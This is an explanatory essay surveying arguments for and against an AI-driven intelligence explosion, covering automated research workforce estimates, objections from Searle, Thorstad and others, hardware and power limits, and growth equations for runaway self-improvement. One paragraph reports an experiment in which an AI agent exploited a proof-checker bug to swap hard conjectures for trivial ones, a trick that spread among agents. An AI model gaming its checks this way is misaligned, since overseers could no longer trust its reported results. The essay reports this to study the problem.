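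Software matters first because this loop is fast. A company can use an improved model to work on the next improvement almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes years of manufacturing and construction to put into use. AI research may also be easier to automate than most other work because it happens mainly on computers and has many clear measures of success. AI companies have a strong commercial motive to automate it, and they know their own work better than anyone else's.

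A leading AI company now employs thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems are good enough, a single company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, or one working day. At half a million tokens per researcher per day, ten trillion tokens is equivalent to the daily work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

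The estimates assume that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as present systems. They also count all of the company's capacity for running models, much of which now serves customers. But even if the lowest estimate is right and the company can spare only one per cent of its capacity, it would have 20,000 automated researchers, more than its human staff.

The number measures an amount of work and is a poor guide to the quality of the ideas. Many copies of one model may pursue the same idea at once, and some problems have to be solved one step after another. Chan and colleagues grant that an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. They point out that this could help their case, because a head count would then understate the value of a more capable model.

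Some proponents argue that a bigger workforce would speed up AI research because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were a tenth as numerous or worked a tenth as fast. But it doesn't follow as easily as they imply that adding researchers would speed progress up dramatically. A restaurant that lost nine of its ten cooks would serve far fewer meals, but hiring ninety more wouldn't let it serve ten times as many, because it wouldn't have enough stoves.

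Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, so this kind of feedback is not new. Chan and colleagues think AI research could differ because AI would take over a growing share of the work people do, so each software advance would speed up more of the research. If AI did all of the work, the workforce would grow as fast as software efficiency. The price of a given level of performance from a language model has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a company could run a hundred times as many automated researchers after roughly eight months to two years. Software improvements alone would take longer, because cheaper hardware explains part of the fall in price. The number of human researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow a hundredfold.

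### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues accept that four things would counteract the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time.

In computer hardware, farming and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has required more and more research labour. The paper responds that the automated workforce would also grow. It compares the two trends using r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Fully automated research accelerates if r is above 1. The central estimates it uses are all above 1, but they rest on limited data.

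*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, illustrates how quickly the supply of researchers could grow. Keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A company could start 18 times as many automated researchers within hours if it reassigned chips from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones. The comparison is a little generous, because research gets harder with progress rather than with time. If chips improved ten times as fast, the industry would need the same increase in staff in a tenth of the time.

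Compute is a harder problem for the software argument, because researchers in a software-only explosion have to run all their experiments on roughly the same stock of chips. If small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, an enormous workforce can make good use of those chips. But if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible.

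Forethought had suggested that better algorithms would get around this limit by reducing the computation each experiment needs. But they would also reduce the computation needed for the largest training runs, and a company would probably use the savings to train a more capable model. If an experiment must use one per cent of the computation of the largest run, the company can still run only as many experiments as before. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments and might learn to do it better.

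Data is also a limit, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have found another source of data by having a model attempt problems and learn from whether its attempts succeed. This method suits AI research, where an agent can change a training program and see whether the result improves, but it is less suited to biology, where the answer may depend on a slow and expensive experiment. AI might therefore improve faster at easily checked tasks such as code and mathematics without speeding up across economically useful work as a whole. Chalmers had the same worry when he wondered which other abilities would improve along with programming.

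A task that AI cannot do may become a bottleneck, limiting the whole process however fast the other steps become. If AI did 90 per cent of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast, or a hundred times if AI did 99 per cent. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite an economic model in which fast enough automation leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But the model includes hardware research as well as software, and nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard.

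Training a frontier model can take three months or more, so a company that trained each generation from scratch could produce only about four a year, however clever its researchers were. That could still be an intelligence explosion if each generation brought as much progress as several years do now. Developers might also keep improving a model after its main training, or find ways to train new ones faster, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

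They conclude that there is a coherent path to a software-driven explosion, consistent with the existing evidence, but they do not think automation has yet raised research productivity enough to start one. Their case is strongest on the size of the potential workforce and much weaker on whether that workforce could find enough useful experiments to run.

### Other routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues treat the loop as part of a broader question about how AI might get from AGI (artificial general intelligence) to superintelligence. They take AGI to mean roughly the abilities of a median person. A superintelligence, in their definition, would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner.

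They describe four routes, which could run in parallel:

- scaling, in which developers go on adding compute, data and larger models;
- a new paradigm, such as a different architecture or a different way of training;
- group agents, in which many AI systems together achieve what none could alone;
- recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up its own research and development.

The route through groups matters because it does not depend on the proportionality thesis. Even if AI systems never got beyond the level of a median person, developers could still run more of them, because effective compute (the amount of hardware, adjusted for better algorithms) has been growing about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to replace each AI system now running with more copies than there are people. Copies can also share what they learn and exchange information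 much faster than people can talk.

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of much faster copies would amount to a superintelligence. They leave open which problems such a group could solve, and some problems may not divide into parts. If enough fast copies do amount to a superintelligence, steady growth in computing could produce one without an intelligence explosion.

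Recursive improvement can take several forms. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors, or produce proofs, tools and data that later systems reuse. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman chess by learning from games it had played against itself, with no change to its basic design. Groups of AI systems could also specialise and use the resources they saved for further growth. It is uncertain whether this process would lead to an intelligence explosion, stall quickly or do something in between.

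Like Vinge's, the four routes are less independent than they look in a list. Scaling and group agents both need much more compute, so a collapse in investment would hurt both. Better software or a new paradigm could make up for some of the loss, but testing the new ideas would still require chips.

*From AGI to ASI* describes some of the same obstacles as Chan and colleagues' paper, including shortages of data and the growing difficulty of research. It also describes an "abstraction barrier". AI systems learn mostly from human writing, so they may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. The paper considers it highly improbable that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to general relativity. AI systems have already found things that people had not, such as faster methods for multiplying matrices. But people had framed that problem, so the result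 does not settle whether AI can form fundamental new concepts.

Another obstacle is that a self-improvement loop needs a reliable way to recognise improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents objected and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats. A company that chose its next model by that checker's scores would have rewarded cheating. Chan and colleagues cite clear measures of success as one reason to expect AI research to be automated early, but a measure that works for a modest model may fail when a stronger one finds ways to exploit it.

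People might also decide to slow down. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people, or the machines themselves, might not want to build the next generation. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not block such research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. Genewein and colleagues likewise think economic and military rivalry could override the pressure to slow down. Chan and colleagues still want governments to prepare for a slowdown. They propose that policymakers consider limits on how much AI capabilities may rise within a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres.

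## The case against an intelligence explosion

In his 2012 reply to the 26 commentaries on his argument, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly expected a singularity and seven that wholeheartedly rejected one, though only three of those seven addressed his premises in detail. These and later objections differ in how much they would rule out. If machines can never do what human researchers do, there will be no intelligence explosion. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, or nobody can build power stations fast enough, an explosion could still happen, but it might be slower or end sooner.

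### Whether machines can think

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rule book. People outside slip questions in Chinese under the door. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the book prescribes in response and slips them back. The people outside think a native speaker wrote the replies, but the man still doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols only by their shape, so running a program, however good, cannot amount to understanding.

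Searle later conceded even less. As Preston reconstructs his argument, a physical process counts as computation only because somebody treats its states as symbols, much as ink counts as a word only to a reader. On this view, a thought has meaning whether or not anybody interprets it, so computation alone could never produce one. Searle applied this view to superintelligence in a 2014 review of a book by Bostrom. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). He concluded that there was no real danger of them rising up and killing people by themselves.

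But an intelligence explosion requires only machines that design better machines. If someone asked Searle's Chinese room for a faster way to train a neural network and it returned one that worked, engineers could use it whether or not anything in the room understood the question. AI has already made contributions of this kind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University lists a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, code for new AI systems, and experiments that improve existing ones step by step. A chess program can also capture its opponent's queen without having motivation in Searle's sense. His argument matters for whether machines that design better machines would be conscious, but it gives no reason to expect them to stop improving.

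Other commentators feared that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that if these are essential to intelligence, developers can build them in, for example by giving an AI a robot body and putting it among other intelligent systems. That could take much longer than writing software, so it may delay an intelligence explosion.

Roger Penrose's objection would be more serious if it were right, because it concerns what machines can do. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable by those rules. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so the mathematician's mind cannot be following any such set of rules. He looked to quantum processes in the brain for an explanation. The usual reply is that a mathematician can see the statement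 is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about rules as complicated as those that might describe a human mind.

Selmer Bringsjord, one of the seven sceptics, made a related argument from the theory of computation. He argued that an ordinary computer can never create a system that computes things no ordinary computer can, so AI could never rise above the level of ordinary computers. Chalmers answered that intelligence can vary widely within that level. If human minds are computable, he argued, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to it, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top. If human minds are not computable, some natural process must make them so, and engineers might learn to use it too.

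Even if Penrose were right, an AI that could not recognize that a Gödel statement is true could still find a way to halve the cost of a training run.

### Intelligence as a single quantity

Chalmers imagines machines 10 per cent more intelligent than their makers, which assumes that intelligence comes in amounts. In the talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski objected that people can define intelligence only by pointing to themselves, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity that designers could keep increasing or a balance between abilities that interfere with one another. He also doubted that a mind could improve itself piece by piece. A neurosurgeon cannot find the part of her brain that makes her good at surgery and operate on it to improve, because the parts of a brain are too closely connected.

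The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had argued similarly that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could design a better one. Machine learning has weakened both points. Engineers try to improve a network's programming by changing the data, the learning algorithm or the amount of training, and then measure whether the new network programs better. They do this without locating the network's programming skill and adjusting it directly.

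Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, made the economic version of the objection in 2011. Machines had taken over human intelligence one piece at a time, first arithmetic, later accounting and typesetting. Each piece grew explosively for a while, but intelligence in general did not. Because modern economies reward specialisation, he expected specialised machines to beat any general one soundly in the market. This prediction has been mostly wrong so far. The same language model can write code, translate a contract and answer questions about it, and companies build their products on such models. Specialised programs still win where one narrow task matters a great deal, as in chess.

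Szabo made a better point, which is that a program meant to evolve its own code cannot simulate its future runs without actually running them. A machine that invents a new training method may likewise have to do a training run to find out whether the method works.

Another difficulty is choosing a scale for intelligence. The AI researcher Toby Walsh pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale matters for one of the objections in Thorstad (2024), *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, researchers applied exponentially more computing power and got only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion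 in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, a claim few people would want to make.

The chess evidence is weaker than it looks. A lead of 400 rating points means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line, but the ratio of its score to a fixed opponent's grows tenfold every decade. The same argument is harder to make for weather forecasting, because people care directly about how many days ahead a forecast is reliable.

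The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought any measure of intelligence people devised would be too centred on people. Chalmers replied that it would at least measure something people care about. Chan and colleagues adopt a better reply, setting aside general intelligence and asking only whether skill at AI research can amplify itself. Dennett's objection then does little to rule out an explosion, though it is still a good reason to distrust phrases such as "a thousand times human intelligence".

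Thorstad counts the philosopher Jesse Prinz among the commentators who doubted that general intelligence is a coherent idea. In his reply, Chalmers answered a different argument of Prinz's. Prinz suggested that if superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they have probably arisen already and created many simulated worlds, so people are probably living in one. The creators would then destroy humanity before its machines could threaten them. Chalmers thought most simulations would run unobserved, like jobs that scientists leave running overnight, and would pose little danger to their creators. Prinz also suggested that disease, weapons or environmental destruction might end the human race first. Chalmers could accept this, because he had claimed only that superintelligence would come absent "defeaters" such as these disasters, which would not show that machines are incapable of an explosion.

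### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. If machine intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Most defenders of an intelligence explosion argue for faster growth, and in one of Bostrom's models the thousandfold increase takes just under eighteen months. Thorstad considers such claims very implausible to begin with, so he thinks their defenders need strong evidence and must do more than show that the growth is physically possible.

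The economist Robin Hanson had made almost the opposite complaint, that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter because human intelligence is growing anyway. Scores on IQ tests have risen by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, much less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, and each later one takes more work. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

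Thorstad's most relevant example is the computer chip. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, found that the research needed to keep up Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, which means that research productivity in semiconductors halved about every ten years. Fisher and Severini cite the same team's estimate of a halving about every thirteen years for research in general. Thorstad adds that AIs doing the research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

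The figures for chips are less discouraging than they first appear. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The research needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold over that period, or about 14 per cent from one doubling to the next. Suppose that AI systems did all of the research, and that each doubling of chip performance also doubled their research capacity. Capacity would grow by 100 per cent while the research needed grew by 14 per cent, so each doubling would take only 57 per cent as long as the one before. Thorstad warns that even a small decline compounds over many cycles. It does, but research capacity would compound faster. After fifty doublings, the next would need about 800 times as much research, but capacity would be about a million billion times as large.

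The example leaves out the factories, machines and experiments that chip research also needs. It also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work. A reader doubted that assumption in an online discussion with Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author about *rebooting the singularity*, their reply to Thorstad and other critics. The reader argued that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all of her blind spots. A co-author answered that the copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, while a company that hires more people has to accept weaker candidates. The reader may be right that twice as many copies would do less than twice as much useful work. But if doubling their number raised output by only 41 per cent, each doubling of chip performance would still take about 81 per cent as long as the last.

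Diminishing returns alone do not rule out an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad acknowledges that many models of one already include them. The history of chips is no evidence that the difficulty of research must grow faster than machines' ability to do it.

Thorstad's objections to particular arguments for an explosion are stronger. Bostrom calculated an AI system's rate of progress by dividing the design effort put into it by its resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. He supposed that such systems doubled in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as systems improve. He thought this roughly matched Moore's law combined with advances in software. But effort was not constant, since chip research came to need eighteen times as much of it, and computing capacity is not the same as intelligence.

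Some of Bostrom's other suggestions are plausible but prove less than he needed. He thought an AI might improve quickly by absorbing something like the Library of Congress. Thorstad replied that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has improved people's abilities only to a limited extent.

Chalmers's comparison of Alan Turing with an average person has a similar weakness, because it concerns one moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers himself repeated a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley had suggested. If people could train a superteacher better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects that, partly because a pupil's brain can hold only so much. An AI's designers can give it a larger network, but the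 parody still shows that Good's argument needs evidence about how much each generation gains.

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck would be enough to slow self-improvement. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and it is hard to believe that people could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong argument against an explosion within hours or days, but a weaker one against several years of software progress happening in a single year, because that progress would not have to wait for new mines to be built.

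If Thorstad is right, the best-known argument that AI will cause a catastrophe also loses support, because rival projects would have time to catch up with any leader and people would have time to react. Davidson and his co-author reply that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is nearly as worrying as the strong one and much easier to defend.

### Growth curves that flatten

Accelerating growth has happened before. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that population and economic growth had both sped up over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a curve of this kind, and it reached an infinite population on 13 November 2026. That date passed three weeks ago, and the world has a little over eight billion people. Population growth had begun to slow long before then, as people chose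 to have smaller families.

Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near*, thinks technological growth will level off. He argues that anything that grows under competition has a natural limit and follows an S-curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle part of the curve for endless exponential growth. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil answers that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

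Modis's method has failed at least once. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people using it to level off at about 72 per cent. In the United States it has passed 90 per cent. Fisher and Severini point out that an S-curve at least suits a percentage, which can never exceed 100. Technology as a whole has no such maximum, so a forecaster who fits an S-curve to it is assuming that a limit exists.

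It is also very hard to estimate a curve's ceiling from its early part. Suppose two technologies start at 1 and at first double every year, but the first levels off at a thousand and the second at a million. After five years, the first is at 31 and the second at 32. Small measurement errors would hide that difference, even though the second ceiling is a thousand times as high as the first.

In some models, growth becomes infinite on a fixed date. Ord argues that something will almost certainly stop the real process before then, but if AI has already become many thousands of times more capable, the model may have described most of the rise correctly. Cegłowski, though a sceptic, grants that while intelligence probably has some limit, there is no particular reason to think people are close to it. He says the cleverest possible mind could be twice as clever as a person or sixty thousand times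 as clever, and calls this an empirical question that nobody knows how to answer.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued against Chalmers that gains which keep shrinking will approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as a gain of at least a fixed size. That answers the formal objection but leaves open whether machines can keep taking steps of that size. His better reply was that even if machines soon reached a limit on the quality of their thinking, they could still become faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did in five years. Such a being would be far more capable than any person, even if a person could have had each of its thoughts.

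An S-curve rules out infinite growth, which few people expect anyway, but its steep middle part could still be an intelligence explosion. The explosion would be small if the curve flattened soon after machines passed the best human researchers.

### Chips, power and data

Chips are approaching a physical limit. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, that circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. According to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil expected chip technology to reach the limits of silicon in about 2020, but he thought some other technology would take over.

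Chipmakers are still using silicon in 2026, and they have kept up the pace by specialising. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured the chips that run most AI. The chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a fast and fairly imprecise kind that suits neural networks, has doubled every 1.43 years. Their price has doubled about every five years and their power consumption about every fifteen. These trends imply that computing per dollar doubles about every two years, and computing per watt about every nineteen months.

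These figures can be used to test an argument by Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who works on making large models run on less hardware. In December 2025, he argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) that such chips would no longer improve meaningfully. He thought their performance per dollar had peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features chipmakers could add only once, such as less precise arithmetic. Because steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources, he expected the scaling of models to continue for only one more year, or perhaps two.

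Nvidia introduced hardware for 16-bit arithmetic only in 2016, so most of the measured trend comes from the years after Dettmers's peak. He could reply that much of that trend reflects the one-off features he had in mind. Del Sozzo and colleagues partly agree, since they consider it implausible that chipmakers can keep gaining speed by using fewer bits. Memory is also falling behind. At the measured rates, chips become about 127 times as fast in ten years but fetch data from main memory only about eight times as fast.

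Prices in 2026 give him some further support. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, estimated that Nvidia's Rubin chips might cost close to five times as much per watt as the previous Blackwell generation, so buyers may not benefit much from the gain in speed. But Lockwood also cites an analysis in which the value of a chip's computing time falls by 70 to 80 per cent in two years. That fall would be unlikely unless the same computing were becoming much cheaper. A commenter on Dettmers's essay raised the possibility that analogue chips could be far more efficient, but they would first have to work at the scale of today's data centres.

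Dettmers has a stronger argument about resources. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the computing demands of large AI models have doubled every six to ten months, faster than chips improve. To keep up, developers have to use between 1.4 and 2.5 times as many chips each year. If they doubled the number every year for a decade, they would need about a thousand times as many chips as now and, because each chip would also draw more power, about 1,600 times as much electricity.

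The argument over electricity began in earnest in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and expected an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. He projected that the largest training cluster would draw about one gigawatt in 2026, ten in 2028 and a hundred in 2030, the last equal to roughly a fifth of current US electricity generation. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied in a video that he had badly underestimated the limits on energy and data.

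A lack of power has not stopped the expansion yet. The forecast *model size scaling in 2023 2031* puts OpenAI's computing capacity at two gigawatts at the end of 2025 and plausibly above four at the end of 2026. These figures cover all of the company's sites, including those that serve customers, while Aschenbrenner was describing a single cluster. Still, his projection of a one-gigawatt cluster in 2026 no longer looks extravagant, though his figure for 2030 does. Even if OpenAI doubled its capacity every year from four gigawatts, it would have 64 gigawatts at the end of 2030, spread over many places. Hossenfelder's objection could therefore still prove right about the end of the decade.

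Fisher and Severini describe a danger called model collapse. If AI systems produce most of the text that later systems learn from, errors can build up from one generation to the next. Developers can avoid much of this where they can check the answers, by keeping only programs that run or proofs that hold.

Dettmers's deadline is at most a year away. Models kept improving in 2026 without the slowdown he expected, and Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts of automated AI research earlier. His argument, like Hossenfelder's, is strongest against an explosion that depends on ever larger data centres. Better software on existing chips could still drive an explosion after chip progress halted, but only if researchers kept finding large efficiency gains through experiments that those chips could run.

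## When self-improvement runs away: the mathematics

A short equation separates software progress that would speed up on a fixed stock of chips from progress that would fade. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a company can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. The simplest model of the feedback loop is

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising, k is a constant that sets the pace, and A^p is A raised to the power p. The value of p determines how strongly the current level of AI affects the speed of improvement. If p is 0, the current level has no effect. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if p is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

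To go from 2 to 4, A has to rise twice as far as it did from 1 to 2. If it is also rising twice as fast, the second doubling takes exactly as long as the first. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before, which gives three kinds of growth:

- If p is below 1, growth fades. A never stops rising and has no ceiling, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.
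- If p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. This is a finite-time singularity.

The function 1/(10 − t), which has no value at year ten, follows the equation with p = 2. So do the curve von Foerster fitted to world population and Solomonoff's example of chips designed by ever faster machines, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last.

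### Duplicated work and harder ideas

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for research in general that shows where p comes from:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is their individual productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes the same group of researchers about 41 per cent longer than the last.

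With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, so progress fades. Jones argued that technology had grown exponentially because better technology let the population grow, which supplied more researchers.

If AI software does all of the research, research labour equals the company's compute multiplied by A. Substituting this for L raises the exponent on A by λ, so p = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β. Toby Ord notes that Solomonoff and Moravec had made the same substitution decades earlier, for AI that speeds up chip design.

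Most of the recent literature states this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which measures the returns to research effort. If research effort grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing r times as fast, because at that rate the extra researchers exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find. So A doubles r times each time cumulative effort doubles.

Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio, while Ord uses it for the power p. The two numbers are usually different, but they cross 1 together. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the link between them, which can be written as p − 1 = β × (r − 1), where r is the ratio.

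### A worked example

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Each time A doubles, ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the same percentage growth takes about 1.78 times as many researchers. But doubling A supplies twice as many. Here r is 1.2 and p is 1.1, and each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes a little over eleven months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes about 15 years.

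If duplication is worse and λ is only 0.4, keeping up the pace takes about 2.4 times as many researchers for each doubling of A, but each doubling supplies only twice as many. Then r is 0.8 and p is 0.9, and each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, so growth does not run away.

| Gain in A | Years if p = 0.9 | Years if p = 1 | Years if p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
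| About a thousandfold | 13.9 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| About a millionfold | 41.8 | 20.0 | 11.2 |
| About a billionfold | 97.5 | 30.0 | 13.1 |
| Without limit | Never | Never | 14.9 |

After an eightfold gain, the fading path and the runaway path are only five months apart. Real measurements of AI progress are much too rough to detect that difference, so we can't tell from an estimate of r close to 1 whether progress will eventually fade or run away.

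Li and colleagues studied a version of the model in which improvements arrive at random moments, more often as A rises. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the date of the singularity becomes harder to predict. They took r to be about 1.39 and the initial growth rate to be equivalent to one doubling every four and a half months. With these values, the smooth equation reaches infinity after about 17 months. If each random improvement adds 1 per cent to A, nine in ten random histories reach infinity between 15.5 and 18 months. If each improvement doubles A, the range is from about 10 to 32 months.

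Li and colleagues also asked how soon an observer could tell such a process from steady growth with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. With 1 per cent improvements, the observer would know after six to seven months on average, with about ten months left. With improvements that double A, the observer would need about 17 months and have less than two left. The calculation assumes the observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the initial pace exactly, which nobody watching a real AI company does. Li and colleagues offer the numbers to illustrate their theorems, not as forecasts.

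Even if r is below 1, progress could accelerate, because better AI earns money, which buys chips and data that improve AI further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strengths of the software and economic loops add together. If the software loop has strength 0.8, progress still accelerates when the economic loops contribute more than 0.2.

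Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the condition for explosive growth in an economy where progress in one sector helps research in others. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. But the economic feedback loops are slow because they need new factories.

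### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with A^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a fixed date. Ord showed in August 2026 that this result comes from the choice of formula. He replaced A^p with an arbitrary function f(A) and looked for growth that was faster than exponential but had no singularity.

His main example is dA/dt = A × log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises as long as A does, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A grows only exponentially, so A remains finite at every future date. For example, if the number of zeros in A doubles every year, A goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. After ten years it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros.

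A given f(A) leads to a singularity if A reaches infinity in a finite time. A small rise dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. As long as f(A) stays positive, so that growth never stalls, there is a singularity if and only if this integral is finite.

Doubling times make the test easier to picture. When p is 1.1, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last, so the times add up to a finite total. Under A × log A, the doubling times also shrink, but roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The sum of that series passes 5 after 83 terms, 10 after about 12,000, and eventually any other number, so infinitely many doublings would take forever.

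The gap between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in equations of this kind. A × log A falls within it, but squaring log A brings the singularity back. Ord thinks A × log A could arise if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil suggested the same formula in 2003 and preferred it because it avoided infinity. But a small amount of duplication, or ideas that get slightly harder to find, would push growth out of the gap. Without time delays, the formula would be little more than a curiosity.

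### Why generation time matters

In the equations so far, every gain, however small, feeds back into research at once. In reality the generation time is never zero, because a company has to design, train and test a system before the system can help build its successor.

Suppose every generation takes at least six months. A company can then complete only finitely many generations before any given date, and each one adds a finite amount to A. So A is finite on every date, however large the gains are. The same argument rules out a finite-time singularity whenever generation time is fixed or has a lower limit above zero.

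Suppose each generation takes six months and adds the square of the current level, A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, then reaches about ten trillion after the sixth generation, three years in. The corresponding continuous equation, with p = 2, reaches infinity after six months.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result with a different model, in which A rises continuously but the research workforce depends on what A was some fixed time ago. Any delay, however short, prevents the singularity, but their result also shows that this offers little reassurance. With a delay of three months and r at about 1.39, the logarithm of A, and so roughly its number of digits, doubles about every 6.4 months. Growth that fast would hit some physical limit within a few years.

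A singularity is possible only if generations keep getting shorter. Ord proved that it requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one. Exceeding one requirement does not make up for missing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if A grows enormously in each generation, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. If generations shrink slightly faster, there is a singularity even if each adds less to A than the last, provided the gains do not shrink too quickly.

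A curve gets steeper if each step rises further or takes less time, but it can become vertical only if the steps keep getting shorter. Ord therefore warns against relying on doubling time. In the example that runs 1, 2, 6, 42, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at six months.

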